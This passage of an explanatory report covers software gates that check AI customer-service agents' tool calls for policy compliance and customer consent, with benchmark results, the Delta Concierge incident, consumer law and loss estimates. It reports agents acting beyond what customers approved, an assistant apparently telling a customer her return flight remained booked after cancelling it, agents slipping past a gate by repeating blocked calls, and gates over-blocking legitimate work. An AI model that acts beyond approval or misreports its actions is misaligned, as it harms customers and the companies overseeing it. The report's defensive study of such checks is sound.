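- E is the set of tools that can make the condition true.

In the shop's case, E contains the two lookup tools and G contains every tool, so the rule causes a deadlock. Removing the tools in E from G fixes this. The agent can then look up the customer, and the rule still blocks every other tool until it has done so.

A stronger model doesn't remove the need for this check. When the developers had a leading model translate the airline's policy, it produced an authentication rule that blocked all 14 of the airline's tools. The simulated airline has no authentication tool, so nothing could have lifted the block. Another check caught that rule before it took effect.

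The program checks one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. For example, one rule might block the customer lookup until the agent has opened an order, while another blocks opening an order until the agent has looked up the customer. Each rule passes the check by itself, but together they block both tools.

### Rules that work but are wrong

Static verification can't show that a rule matches what the company intended. The telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that bans payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every check because it had no structural fault.

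*NOMOS* found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. Any company with old transcripts could easily run this test before switching on a gate. The test is less likely to find rules that block only an occasional valid request or that let forbidden requests through.

For basic economy tickets, the compiler blocked the tool that changes flights. But the agent also uses that tool to change cabins, so the block also stops some legitimate upgrades. To enforce the policy correctly, the gate would have to compare the flights in the proposed call with those in the reservation.

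Missing data can also cause failures, depending on how the rule is phrased. In NOMOS, a precondition blocks the call until the gate has evidence that the condition is true, while a prohibition blocks the call only if the gate has evidence that the prohibition applies. If the agent has never looked up a ticket's cabin, a rule that requires "not basic economy" would block the change, but a rule that forbids changes to "basic economy" would let it through. The two rules sound equivalent, but the second fails when the company most needs the gate, which is when the agent has skipped the lookup.

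With these faults repaired or at least limited, the developers tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model, and counted violations using separate handwritten rules. The gate cut the share of write actions that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These figures overstate what checks on records alone can achieve, because most of the blocked calls lacked the customer's confirmation. The rule on grounds for cancelling accounted for about 52 of the airline's 226 blocks (23%).

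The airline's agent also carried out 116 write actions instead of 353. The gate doesn't seem to have reduced violations by stopping useful work. The airline's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while the shop's fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither change is statistically significant, though the airline's agent became significantly more likely to pass the same task two, three or four times in a row.

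### Rules about the order of events

Some preconditions, such as the shop's limit of one exchange per order, depend on earlier events as well as on the current record. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built LEANGUARD, a gate that can enforce such rules. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that people also use to write mathematical proofs a computer can check.

LEANGUARD keeps a log of events, and its rules can refer to the past in three ways:

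- PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE means that a condition has held without interruption since an earlier event.

A rule can count only events that involve the same order or customer, so an agent that has looked up one order can't use that lookup to justify changing another. LEANGUARD also logs each approved call before it runs. If a connection failure leaves it unclear whether an exchange went through, the agent can't simply submit the exchange again.

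The gate makes its decision as follows:

allow = [at least one permit holds] and [every requirement holds] and [no prohibition applies] and [no check ended in an error]

A permit is a rule that makes a type of action possible, so LEANGUARD blocks anything the rules don't mention. Because of the last condition, it also blocks an action when data is missing or malformed, even if the rule is a prohibition.

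Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the airline, shop and telephone company tasks. Without the gate, agents in 28 runs executed at least 33 write calls that the Lean rules forbid. If each model attempted all 278 tasks, those 28 runs are about 2% of the total. With the gate, the agents executed no forbidden calls. The same rules determined which calls were blocked and which counted as forbidden, so this result shows that the gate enforced the rules, but not that the rules were correct.

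The gate's effect on task success depended on the information it returned to the agent. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call hadn't run, and to 70.9% when it also received the broken rule and a hint. Sankar and colleagues found no significant change with hints, but the largest model did worse with them (71.2%) than without them (75.9%).

Sankar and colleagues also tried having Lean correct the blocked calls. For instance, if an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, Lean can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the rules allow it. This worked for 88 of 252 recorded calls that the gate had blocked because of a wrong value. They haven't used these corrections in live conversations, where the customer would have to confirm the new amount.

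A strict gate can also block work that the company wants done. In LEANGUARD, two of the possible safeguards for the shop and airline were stricter than the written policies, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls. In a separate test of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

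### What a proof guarantees

Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules for every sequence of events. Ordinary tests can't establish this because they cover only the cases someone thought to try. The proof rules out, for example, a programming error that makes the gate evaluate a SINCE condition incorrectly in an unusual conversation.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that the proof doesn't establish. The gate must receive accurate facts, so a wrong booking time in the database can still lead to a wrong cancellation. Every write action must also pass through the gate, because the proof doesn't cover changes the agent makes to the booking system by another route.

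Even when both conditions hold, the proof covers only the formal rules. A language model drafted LEANGUARD's rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a gate can enforce on tool calls. A judge model that read the written policies flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when the agent also received hints. These rates are rough because the judge was one of the tested Qwen models and made mistakes. But some of the remaining violations may well be of policy rules that nobody had translated into formal ones.

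A proof would enforce the telephone company's reversed rule just as well, guaranteeing that the agent never sends a payment request to a customer with an overdue bill. Lean could enforce either reading of the airline's rule on upgraded basic economy tickets, but the airline would still have to decide which one it meant.

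## Checking what the customer agreed to

A customer's consent is harder to check than their eligibility. A program can compare the booking time in the airline's database with the clock, but the database has no field for consent. A customer may write "go ahead", "the second one, same card as before" or "fine, if it's under $50", and the meaning of each depends on earlier messages. Searching for the word "yes" is unreliable because it would miss "please do" and match "yes, but what would I lose?", which isn't consent. Consent can also lapse, for instance if the fare rises after the customer agrees but before the agent makes the tool call.

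Kang and colleagues divide the airline's policy into 43 requirements and find that 29 of them (67%) can't be settled from a tool call's inputs alone. By the labels in their list, 10 of those 29 need only a lookup, so a gate that can look up records itself would be left with 19 (44%) that depend on the conversation. In their later list for the shop, 14 of 28 requirements depend on the conversation.

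They also prove that a check that sees only the call makes an avoidable error, however clever its code:

avoidable error = E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

- A is the proposed call with its inputs.
- H is everything that happened earlier in the conversation.
- p(H, A) is the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both.
- Var(… | A) measures how much this probability varies between conversations that lead to the same call.
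- E is the average over all calls, and the error is a squared error.

Suppose ten conversations end in the same cancellation call, but the customer clearly agreed in only eight of them. The avoidable error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the calls are identical, the gate must either allow all ten, including the two without consent, or block all ten, including the eight that customers approved.

To check what the customer agreed to, a company can have a second model interpret the conversation, or it can have software ask the customer a fixed question whose answer needs no interpretation.

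### PolicyGuard reads the conversation before each write action

The argument for having a model interpret the customer's reply is that customers shouldn't have to learn a special way of saying yes. A model can classify "go ahead" as agreement, and can detect when the customer agreed only because the agent had promised a refund.

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, puts such a model between the agent and the tools:

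1. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each write tool. The booking checklist includes offering insurance and getting a yes after a full summary.
2. When the agent proposes a write action, the checker receives the call, the policy, the checklist and the conversation with its tool results. Read actions go ahead unchecked.
3. The checker marks each item as met or not met. It may count a fact only if a tool result confirms it, and it may overrule the checklist if the policy doesn't require an item in this case.
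4. It returns "pass" or "block". A block includes up to three sentences of advice, such as to offer insurance and then ask for confirmation. The tool doesn't run, and the agent continues from the advice.

The table shows how often agents passed the same airline task four times in a row, without and with PolicyGuard. Each agent's own model also served as its checker.

| Agent | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where it should refuse | 26 tasks that need a change |
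|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from tasks where the agent should refuse, and those mostly test eligibility. Confirmation matters more in tasks that require a change, where only Claude improved, by two tasks. Final-state grading rarely penalises a skipped confirmation, so these scores can't show how many skipped confirmations PolicyGuard prevented, and Kang and colleagues don't count them. GPT-5.4's overall gain was one task out of 114 for the shop and one out of 114 for the telephone company.

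A related experiment removed the messages between agent and customer from the checker's input. In this version, which had no checklist, GPT-5.4 failed all 104 runs of the tasks that need a change. With the messages restored, it passed 26% of them. A checker that must find the customer's agreement but can't see the conversation will block almost everything, so the experiment shows that the checker needs the conversation but doesn't show that it interprets the conversation well.

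The separate checker did better than self-checking. GPT-5.4 passed 58% of the airline tasks four times in a row when a second copy of the model checked its proposed calls, and 50% when it checked them itself with the same policy and checklist. When customers claimed to have already verified their identity and confirmed everything, GPT-5.4 passed 17 of the 24 refusal tasks four times in a row without PolicyGuard and 23 with it.

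### A clear yes that the checker rejected

In one airline task, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." Gemini's checker blocked the change because the reply wasn't the literal word "yes". The agent had passed this task in all four runs without the checker, but passed only once with it.

In another task, the checker required the agent to formally offer insurance and state its cost and benefits, although the customer had already declined it. The agent's passes on that task fell from four to two. Kang and colleagues attribute this block to a checklist that was stricter than the policy. They compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that 5 of the 48 items required something the policy doesn't.

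Kang and colleagues reviewed only selected cases, so they can't say how common such false blocks are. On the tasks that need a change, the checker blocked 36% of the write actions Claude proposed, 41% of GPT-5.4's and 55% of Gemini's. Some of those blocks were surely correct, because an agent can propose the right change before the customer has agreed to it.

Based on the reported totals, PolicyGuard added about 1.1 cents to the cost of the average GPT-5.4 conversation. The delay was more noticeable, with the average airline conversation growing from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT-5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. Using a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the checker removed nearly all of the delay, but the share of tasks GPT-5.4 passed four times in a row fell from 58% to 52%. In *NOMOS*, a reimplementation of PolicyGuard made conversations 74% longer on average.

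### PolicyGuide follows the whole request

A check before each write action comes too late for some mistakes. For example, if an agent tells a customer to change a phone setting before diagnosing the fault, there may be no write action to block. PolicyGuide, published by Kang and colleagues in August 2026, therefore follows each request from start to finish.

A language model first turns the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the steps and the conditions for moving between them. Whenever the customer sends a message, the checker updates its record of every open request, finds the first incomplete step, and tells the agent what to do next. It requires a tool result to confirm eligibility, and it takes the customer's choices and consent from their own messages. A write tool becomes available when the request reaches the step that authorizes it.

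In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, however, the agent can get past this restriction. The software blocks the first unauthorized write action after each customer message and sends the agent a correction. It then blocks nothing more until the customer writes again, so an agent can ignore the correction and repeat the call successfully. A company that wants to prevent unapproved charges would have to keep blocking the call until the customer approves it.

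PolicyGuide raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 passed four times in a row from 46% to 62% for the airline and from 19% to 61% for the telephone company, but only from 60% to 61% for the shop. Most of the shop's rules are simple conditions that the agent can check in any order, so a workflow graph adds little.

One of the tests covered consent, along with identification, diagnosis, corrections and final checks. Two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of these steps in 40 telephone company tasks. GPT-5.4 got the right result and followed every applicable rule in 17.5% of runs by itself, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. These figures don't separate consent from the other rules, but they are better evidence about procedure than the success rates are.

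The improvement is expensive. The checker ran 7 to 11 times per conversation, which cost 34 to 56 cents. An average shop conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35. Much of that time goes into writing an audit of every step, so a shorter audit would presumably help.

### JevAct asks narrower questions

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes a cheaper checker called JevAct. It asks yes-or-no questions prepared in advance, rather than asking a model for an overall verdict. One of the cancellation questions is whether the agent listed the details and the customer explicitly confirmed before the tool call.

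Before each write action, ordinary code checks facts in the tool results. A decision model called Kev then reads the conversation and gives a probability for each answer without writing any text. The gate combines them as follows:

flag = [code finds a violation] or [the allow rule is false]

answer = "no" if P(yes) ≤ 0.05, otherwise "yes"

The allow rule combines the answers so that any one of the airline's four grounds is enough to allow a cancellation. If the gate flags a call, the agent gets feedback and another try. After two revisions, the next proposal runs unchecked.

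This threshold avoids false blocks but can let actions through without the customer's consent. For example, if Kev estimates a 20% probability that the customer confirmed, the gate treats the confirmation as given because 20% is above the 5% threshold. A company could set a stricter threshold for refunds and cancellations than for small corrections, but the tests used one threshold for every write action.

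The developers also drop any question for which Kev confidently finds violations in more than 10% of a tool's practice calls. This removed 17 of the airline's 86 questions. The filter is meant to remove questions that Kev can't answer well, but it can also remove questions that correctly detect a common violation. For example, if an agent often cancelled without asking, the filter could remove the question that would catch this.

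The airline results are mixed. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 36% to 46%. In a separate single run with GPT-4.1, the full gate raised success from 50% to 72%, and the code checks alone raised it to 68%. The questions about the conversation therefore added only two successes out of 50 tasks, well within the variation between runs.

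Kev cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline conversation, so a company could afford to use it to check every write action. But the experiments don't yet show that Kev is good at recognising consent.

### Letting software ask for the yes

Wang and colleagues' gate, published in September 2026 as Authorization Closure Graph, avoids having to interpret the reply. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes a write action. The gate looks up the relevant records and blocks the call if a company rule forbids it.
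2. If the gate needs a fact from the customer, it asks for it in a fixed form. For a cancellation, the customer chooses from five reasons and replies, for example, `cancellation_reason=health`.
3. The gate displays the tool's name, all its inputs and any consequences that need approval, such as a charge or refund. The software writes this display from the proposed call and the current records, so the agent can't leave anything out.
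4. The customer replies "CONFIRM". Any other reply goes back to the agent as ordinary conversation.
5. Just before the call runs, the gate checks that nothing it relied on has changed. It then deducts the approval's single use and runs exactly the call that the customer saw.

The gate keeps a version number for every fact and approval:

run = [every version is the same as at the check] and [uses left ≥ 1]

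If a fare rises from $80 to $120 and falls back to $80, it has a new version even though the amount is the same, so a separate approval of the earlier version no longer counts. A change affects only the approvals that depend on what changed, so when a customer moves one passenger's flight to Saturday, the other passenger's approval stays valid.

The table compares each agent without and with the gate. An unsafe write action is one that breaks the policy or lacks adequate approval.

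| Agent and company | Tasks with an unsafe write action | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 8 → 0 | 68.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, airline | 18 → 4 | 54.0% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, airline | 23 → 2 | 72.0% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shop | 3 → 1 | 87.7% → 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, shop | 15 → 1 | 67.5% → 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shop | 8 → 0 | 80.7% → 82.5% |

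Across all 492 tasks, the gate reduced the number with an unsafe write action from 75 to 8. A simpler gate in the same test also asked customers to confirm the exact action, but it left 41 such tasks, so some of the improvement must come from the first gate's other rules.

Stating the consequences seems to matter too. When Wang and colleagues stopped requiring separate approval of consequences, such as losing the unused part of a travel certificate, the number of unsafe airline tasks rose from 6 to 18 across the three agents.

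These numbers have two weaknesses. Each agent attempted each task only once, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judged which actions were unsafe, with a person settling their disagreements. The judges weren't told which system they were judging, but they read the whole conversation before each action, which presumably included the gate's display and the word "CONFIRM". A model judge may well accept such a formal approval more readily than an equally clear "go ahead".

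### What the fixed question demands of the customer

The customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" would fail this gate too, but would at least know which word to type. In a chat window, a button would remove most of the inconvenience. Requiring an exact reply would be more awkward on the phone, especially when noise already makes it hard for the agent to hear a yes.

Customers may also find the display hard to understand, because a tool's inputs include item numbers, and few customers can tell from a number whether they are getting the right lamp. A company would need to translate the tool call into product names and prices, and the translation would have to be as reliable as the gate.

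Wang and colleagues don't report how many confirmations a customer had to give, but they did test their gate with a limit on requests. They used 936 artificial cases, built from 13 recorded tool calls, in which permissions or facts changed just before the call. When the customer would answer at most four requests, the gate reached the right outcome safely in 91.7% of cases. The rate was 69.4% for a version that asked for everything missing, including what it could have worked out from other answers, and 37.5% for one that discarded every approval after any change. Keeping the approvals that are still valid clearly saves questions, but the cases provide little evidence of how often real customers change their minds.

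A company could avoid much of the dispute between interpretation and fixed questions by using a gate in which software displays the exact action and a model reads the customer's reply. Software is better at writing the summary. When Mistral quoted Omar Rossi $69 for an upgrade that cost $209, a display built from the actual call and the current fare would have shown the right price. A model is better at reading replies such as "yes, please go ahead", because people agree in many different ways. If the model can't determine whether the customer agreed, the gate can ask again. None of these four papers tests that combination.

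### Does a failed call use up the yes?

The gate in *NOMOS* treats a confirmation as used up after a write action. This was the main reason it would have refused five of the six calls to one tool in the replay of old successful conversations. Wang and colleagues' gate is similarly strict, because it counts a single-use approval as used before the call runs.

Suppose a customer approves a $300 booking for two passengers. The agent calls the tool, which rejects the call because a passenger's date of birth is in the wrong format. The agent corrects the format and tries again. The gate blocks the second call because the first one used up the approval, even though the customer has no booking and hasn't been charged.

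The customer shouldn't have to say yes again in this case. An approval covers only one use so that one yes can't authorize two bookings. Nothing was bought in the failed call, and the second call would give the customer exactly what they approved. Asking again would only make them wonder whether they had already paid.

A retry after a data error is rarely identical to the first attempt, though, because the same wrong data would normally fail again. Whether the agent needs a new confirmation depends on whether it changed anything the customer approved. Writing "4 May 1990" as "1990-05-04" doesn't change the booking, but using a different date of birth might, so the agent should at least check the new date with the customer. A different card always needs a new confirmation, as it did when Nadia Brandt's gift card was $7 short.

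If a dropped connection leaves it unclear whether a booking went through, the agent should look for the booking first and try again only if it doesn't exist. Asking the customer to confirm again doesn't help, because the customer doesn't know whether it went through either.

A better rule would be for the gate to reserve the approval when it sends the call:

- If the call succeeds, the approval is used up.
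- If the tool reports an error and nothing has changed, the approval becomes valid again for the same action at the same price.
- If the result is unclear, the approval stays reserved until the agent has checked the record.

This is slightly more lenient than a rule under which every yes expires as soon as the agent makes the call. It still prevents double charges, as long as the tool reliably reports whether anything changed.

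Researchers also find more violations when they count approvals more strictly. *NOMOS* reports a violation rate of 66.3% for an airline agent without a gate under a strict reading of the confirmation requirement, but 36.8% under a more permissive "batch" reading, which apparently lets one yes cover several actions. Nearly half of the violations therefore depend on the choice of reading. The permissive reading seems right when the agent has listed every action before asking, and the strict one when it has listed only some of them.

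### The cost of asking too often

Every extra question makes the conversation longer. On the airline tasks that need a change, PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8 messages to conversations that had averaged 18 to 23. The extra messages are tolerable when a customer is buying a $500 ticket, but irritating when they only want to correct a zip code.

Asking repeatedly after a clear yes is worse, because the customer has no better answer to give. Some agents do this even without a gate, which is why Chen and colleagues' system nudges the agent to act once the customer has approved. A checker that blocks an action the customer has validly approved creates the same problem, because it will usually advise the agent to ask again.

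The greatest risk is that customers stop reading what they confirm. Most people have accepted cookie notices and licence terms unread, and a customer who has typed "CONFIRM" four times may well type it a fifth time without checking the price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers who read the display notice 90% of wrong actions. If 80% of customers read it, confirmation catches 72% of the mistakes (0.9 × 0.8). If constant questions reduce that share to 20%, confirmation catches only 18% (0.9 × 0.2), yet the company's records would show a confirmation for every action in both cases.

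None of the tests of these systems can measure this effect, because a language model plays every customer. A simulated customer doesn't get bored, isn't in a hurry and has no earlier experience of pointless questions. A company could measure the effect by showing volunteers many correct displays and a few with a wrong price, then counting how many of the wrong ones they approve. The drop from 75 to 8 is evidence about what the gate lets through, but it doesn't measure how carefully real customers would read what the gate shows them.

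### Which actions need a separate confirmation

The two approaches would treat common requests differently:

| Situation | If a model reads the conversation | If software asks a fixed question |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has approved an exchange after hearing the items and price | No further question | CONFIRM |
| The customer has asked for an exchange but hasn't heard the price | The agent states the price and asks | CONFIRM, with the price shown |
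| The customer wants to cancel two listed orders | One yes can cover both | One reply can cover both |
| The customer wants an upgrade and then a flight change | One yes may cover both if the agent has explained both | CONFIRM before each step |
| The agent wants to use a different card | A new yes | A new CONFIRM |

A fixed display is worth using for actions where a mistake would cost money or be hard to undo. At the airline, these include bookings, cancellations, flight changes and any payment that forfeits part of a certificate. At the shop, they include cancellations, exchanges and changes to the items in an order, because the customer gets only one chance at each.

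For a small change that the agent can easily reverse, such as correcting a delivery address before the order ships, it should be enough to have a model read the conversation and judge whether the customer agreed. Current policies still require the agent to list the details and get a yes, but the customer shouldn't need to type a special word.

In either case, the gate should check eligibility before it asks for consent. Otherwise, a customer might confirm a cancellation and then learn that the airline doesn't allow it.

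## What these failures mean for agents serving real customers

In August 2026, Delta Air Lines customer Colleen McCarthy complained on social media that the airline's AI assistant had cancelled a flight she wanted to keep. According to the blog View from the Wing (2026), she had used frequent-flyer miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles and wanted to cancel only the outbound flight. Delta Concierge, a service agent in the airline's app, told her that it had cancelled that flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked". But Delta's refund record lists both flights, along with all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes.

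McCarthy wrote that customer service couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way trip home. Delta doesn't appear to have replied in public, and the blog post seems to be the only detailed account.

### What the screenshots establish

The screenshots show that Concierge told McCarthy her return flight was still booked, and that Delta refunded the whole ticket. The blog doesn't quote her request. It reports that Concierge promised to leave the return flight alone, but the message it quotes describes a cancellation that had already happened. Nobody outside Delta can tell whether Concierge listed the details and asked her to confirm before it acted.

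The blog's writer also guesses at the cause. A round trip can be a single ticket, and removing one flight may require the airline to reissue that ticket at a new price. Perhaps Concierge tried to cancel the whole ticket, or Delta's reservation system treated its request that way. The model may then have reported the result McCarthy wanted without checking what had happened.

Delta's announcement of a wider release gives this guess some support. A week after the complaint, the airline opened Concierge to all members of its loyalty programme, as Vasile reported in *Delta Expands Access to AI Assistant* (2026). The announcement, *More control, fewer taps*, doesn't mention McCarthy, but it includes a note that Concierge "only supports full-itinerary cancellations". If the same limit applied when she used it, Concierge couldn't do what she wanted, and it should have told her so or passed her to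 a human.

On that account, Concierge acted without confirmation, because McCarthy had approved the cancellation of one flight and the agent cancelled two. It may also have acted before a policy condition was met, if Delta's rules require the agent to check that the customer wants to cancel the entire booking. Delta hasn't published those rules. Alternatively, the agent may have sent a correct request that the reservation system carried out wrongly, in which case the incident illustrates neither failure. The trace would show whether the reservation system was at fault, since it contains her request, the tool call and the tool's reply.

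### Who bears the loss

By McCarthy's account, she was the one left to pay. She got her miles back, but they no longer covered the trip home.

A November 2025 version of Delta's terms of use for the Concierge beta puts this kind of loss on the customer. It warns customers not to rely on the assistant's responses and disclaims responsibility for inaccuracies and for any losses from taking part in the beta. That might be tolerable for an assistant that only answers questions, because customers can check an answer before acting on it, but when an agent makes a cancellation without confirmation, they have no chance to check it first.

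TechHQ's *Oh, Air Canada! Airline pays out after AI accident* describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow refunds after booking. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have followed a link to the correct policy.

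Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called the first argument "remarkable". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and the tribunal's fees.

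The chatbot in that case only gave information, but the reasoning should extend to an agent that acts. If a chatbot is part of the company when it describes a refund, it is hard to see why it would be a separate entity when it cancels a ticket. The customer's case may even be stronger when an agent acts, because Moffatt's claim depended on his having trusted a statement, while a customer whose ticket is cancelled has lost something whether or not they trusted one.

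The Air Canada decision is a limited guide to how a court would treat a wrong cancellation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, so there was little to dispute about what the chatbot had told him. After a wrong cancellation, the company can reply that the customer asked for it, and the dispute is then over what the customer approved. TechHQ also suggests that a warning about inaccuracies might have protected Air Canada, and Delta's terms contain one. A Canadian small-claims decision also doesn't bind an American court.

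### Two rules written for online orders

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers customers who make a mistake while dealing with a company's "electronic agent". They can escape the effect of the mistake if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. A company can't remove this right through its terms of use.

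Suppose a customer types "the 12th" when they mean the 21st, and a service agent books the flight immediately. The customer can probably get out of the booking because the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. If the agent had listed the date and price and asked for a yes, the customer could no longer get out of it on those grounds, so asking for confirmation protects the company as well as the customer.

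The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 is stricter about payment. Under Article 8(2), a company selling online must show the consumer the main details and the total price directly before the order. It must also make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button's label must make that obligation unmistakable, for example with the words "order with obligation to pay". Otherwise the contract doesn't bind the consumer. The article applies to airline tickets, although much of the directive doesn't.

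A service agent that asks only "Shall I go ahead?" would probably fail this test. A yes to "This will charge $348 to your card. Do you want to buy the ticket?" would presumably pass, but the article discusses buttons and doesn't mention conversations.

Neither rule settles McCarthy's complaint. The American rule covers errors by the customer, and she doesn't seem to have made one. The European rule covers orders that cost money, and a cancellation with a refund creates no obligation to pay. Both rules also leave unclear what happens when a customer's own software gives the confirmation.

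### When the customer also sends an agent

Customers have started to use AI agents of their own. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which can use other apps, send emails and make payments, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. If such an agent tells an airline's service agent "yes, go ahead", the log will contain a confirmation, but the customer may never have seen the price. A check that requires the exact word "CONFIRM" has the same problem, because the customer's agent can type it too.

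United Airlines responded by banning third-party AI agents from booking flights. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) dates the announcement to November 11, 2026. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes a statement in which United warns that customers who share their login details may expose sensitive information. United also warns of unintended purchases, account changes and use of miles. Its other reason is regulatory, because passengers have to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items, and United argues that an AI agent can't make that declaration for them.

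The ban is broader than these reasons require. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that it covers even assistants that work under the traveller's supervision, unless United has given written permission. A customer could watch every step, approve the exact fare and still break the rules. United also says it will cancel such bookings without notice, which conflicts with the aim of protecting customers from unintended changes to their reservations.

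Commercial interests probably explain part of United's decision to restrict AI agents. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "another middleman", and an analyst told CBS News that searches by AI agents cost airlines money. United has little to lose for now, because few customers use these agents. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, AI agents ordered 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, or about one in 635,000.

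In an interview reported by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, Delta's chief executive described the problem of consent: "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Delta answers agents that ask about fares, but only the customer can take actions such as checking in.

According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, a consumer who gives an agent their bank credentials has presumably authorized its transfers under US payment law, even if the agent goes beyond what they intended. The bank is therefore mostly protected from liability. The commentary identifies no such clear rule for disputes between the customer and the company that provides the agent. Those disputes will depend on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

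The commentary gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all of the customer's stated limits. The connection leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer never ruled this out, but few people would have agreed to it.

Confirmation should come from the customer, and an agent should be able to give it on the customer's behalf only within limits the customer has set. If the customer has approved any nonstop flight under $400, the agent can confirm one at $380. For anything outside those limits, the airline could send its summary to the customer's phone and wait for an answer. Southwest uses a simpler arrangement, in which customers search for flights in ChatGPT but buy them on the airline's website.

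### How often and how badly

A company deciding whether to release a service agent needs to know how often it breaks the rules and how much damage it does when it does so. Rabanser and colleagues keep the two apart and then multiply them:

risk = (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Suppose one agent commits minor violations, with a weight of 0.25, in 8% of tasks, and another commits the most serious kind, with a weight of 1, in 2% of tasks. Both have a risk of 0.02, but a company might release only the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.

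One test checks for unauthorized destructive actions. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads the trace and flags the agent only if it actually cancelled, deleted or changed something that the customer neither requested nor confirmed. It would flag an agent that wrongly cancelled McCarthy's return flight, but not one that skipped the confirmation and cancelled an order immediately after the customer's first message, because the customer had requested that cancellation. The test helps find the worst cases, but a company also needs to count skipped confirmations separately.

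The severity weights are also too coarse for a business decision. The most serious violation counts only four times as much as the least serious, while a lost $5,000 booking costs far more than four times as much as a misspelt street name. Companies know what their tickets and products cost, so they can weight violations by the money lost instead.

### From a violation rate to a monthly loss

The expected loss from one type of action is:

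loss = N × v × h × c

- N is the number of write actions of that type in a month.
- v is the share that break the confirmation rule or a precondition.
- h is the share of those violations that do harm. In the rest, the customer would have said yes, or the precondition was true anyway.
- c is the average cost of a harmful violation, whoever pays it.

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. An airline's agent makes 10,000 cancellations and 90,000 corrections to contact details each month, and it breaks a rule in 1% of each. That rate is close to the one at the simulated bank, where an ordinary agent made 1.4% of its write calls before verification. One violation in 20 does harm, costing $500 for a cancellation and $10 for a correction.

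The airline is considering a gate that would stop 90% of the violations. The gate costs one cent per action and blocks 2% of valid actions. Each false block costs $5 in staff time.

| Per month | Cancellations | Contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 900 |
| Harmful violations | 5 | 45 |
| Loss without the gate | $2,500 | $450 |
| Loss the gate prevents | $2,250 | $405 |
| Cost of false blocks | $990 | $8,910 |
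| Cost of running the gate | $100 | $900 |
| Net benefit | $1,160 | −$9,405 |

Under these assumptions, the gate is worth having for cancellations but not for contact details, even though contact details account for nine times as many violations. But if the gate wrongly blocked just 5% of valid cancellations, it would cost more than it saved.

The formula is least reliable when the errors have a common cause. View from the Wing points out that a bad human agent damages one reservation at a time, while a faulty AI system can damage thousands in the same way. Suppose 3% of the airline's customers who cancel want to drop only one flight, and the agent cancels the whole ticket every time. The agent would then make 300 wrong cancellations a month, costing $150,000, or 60 times the loss in the table. A company should check violations by request type before it relies on the average.

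When a company estimates the cost of its agent's mistakes, it should count customers' losses as well as its own. Otherwise, an airline whose terms of use shift the cost to customers could calculate that its agent's mistakes cost almost nothing.

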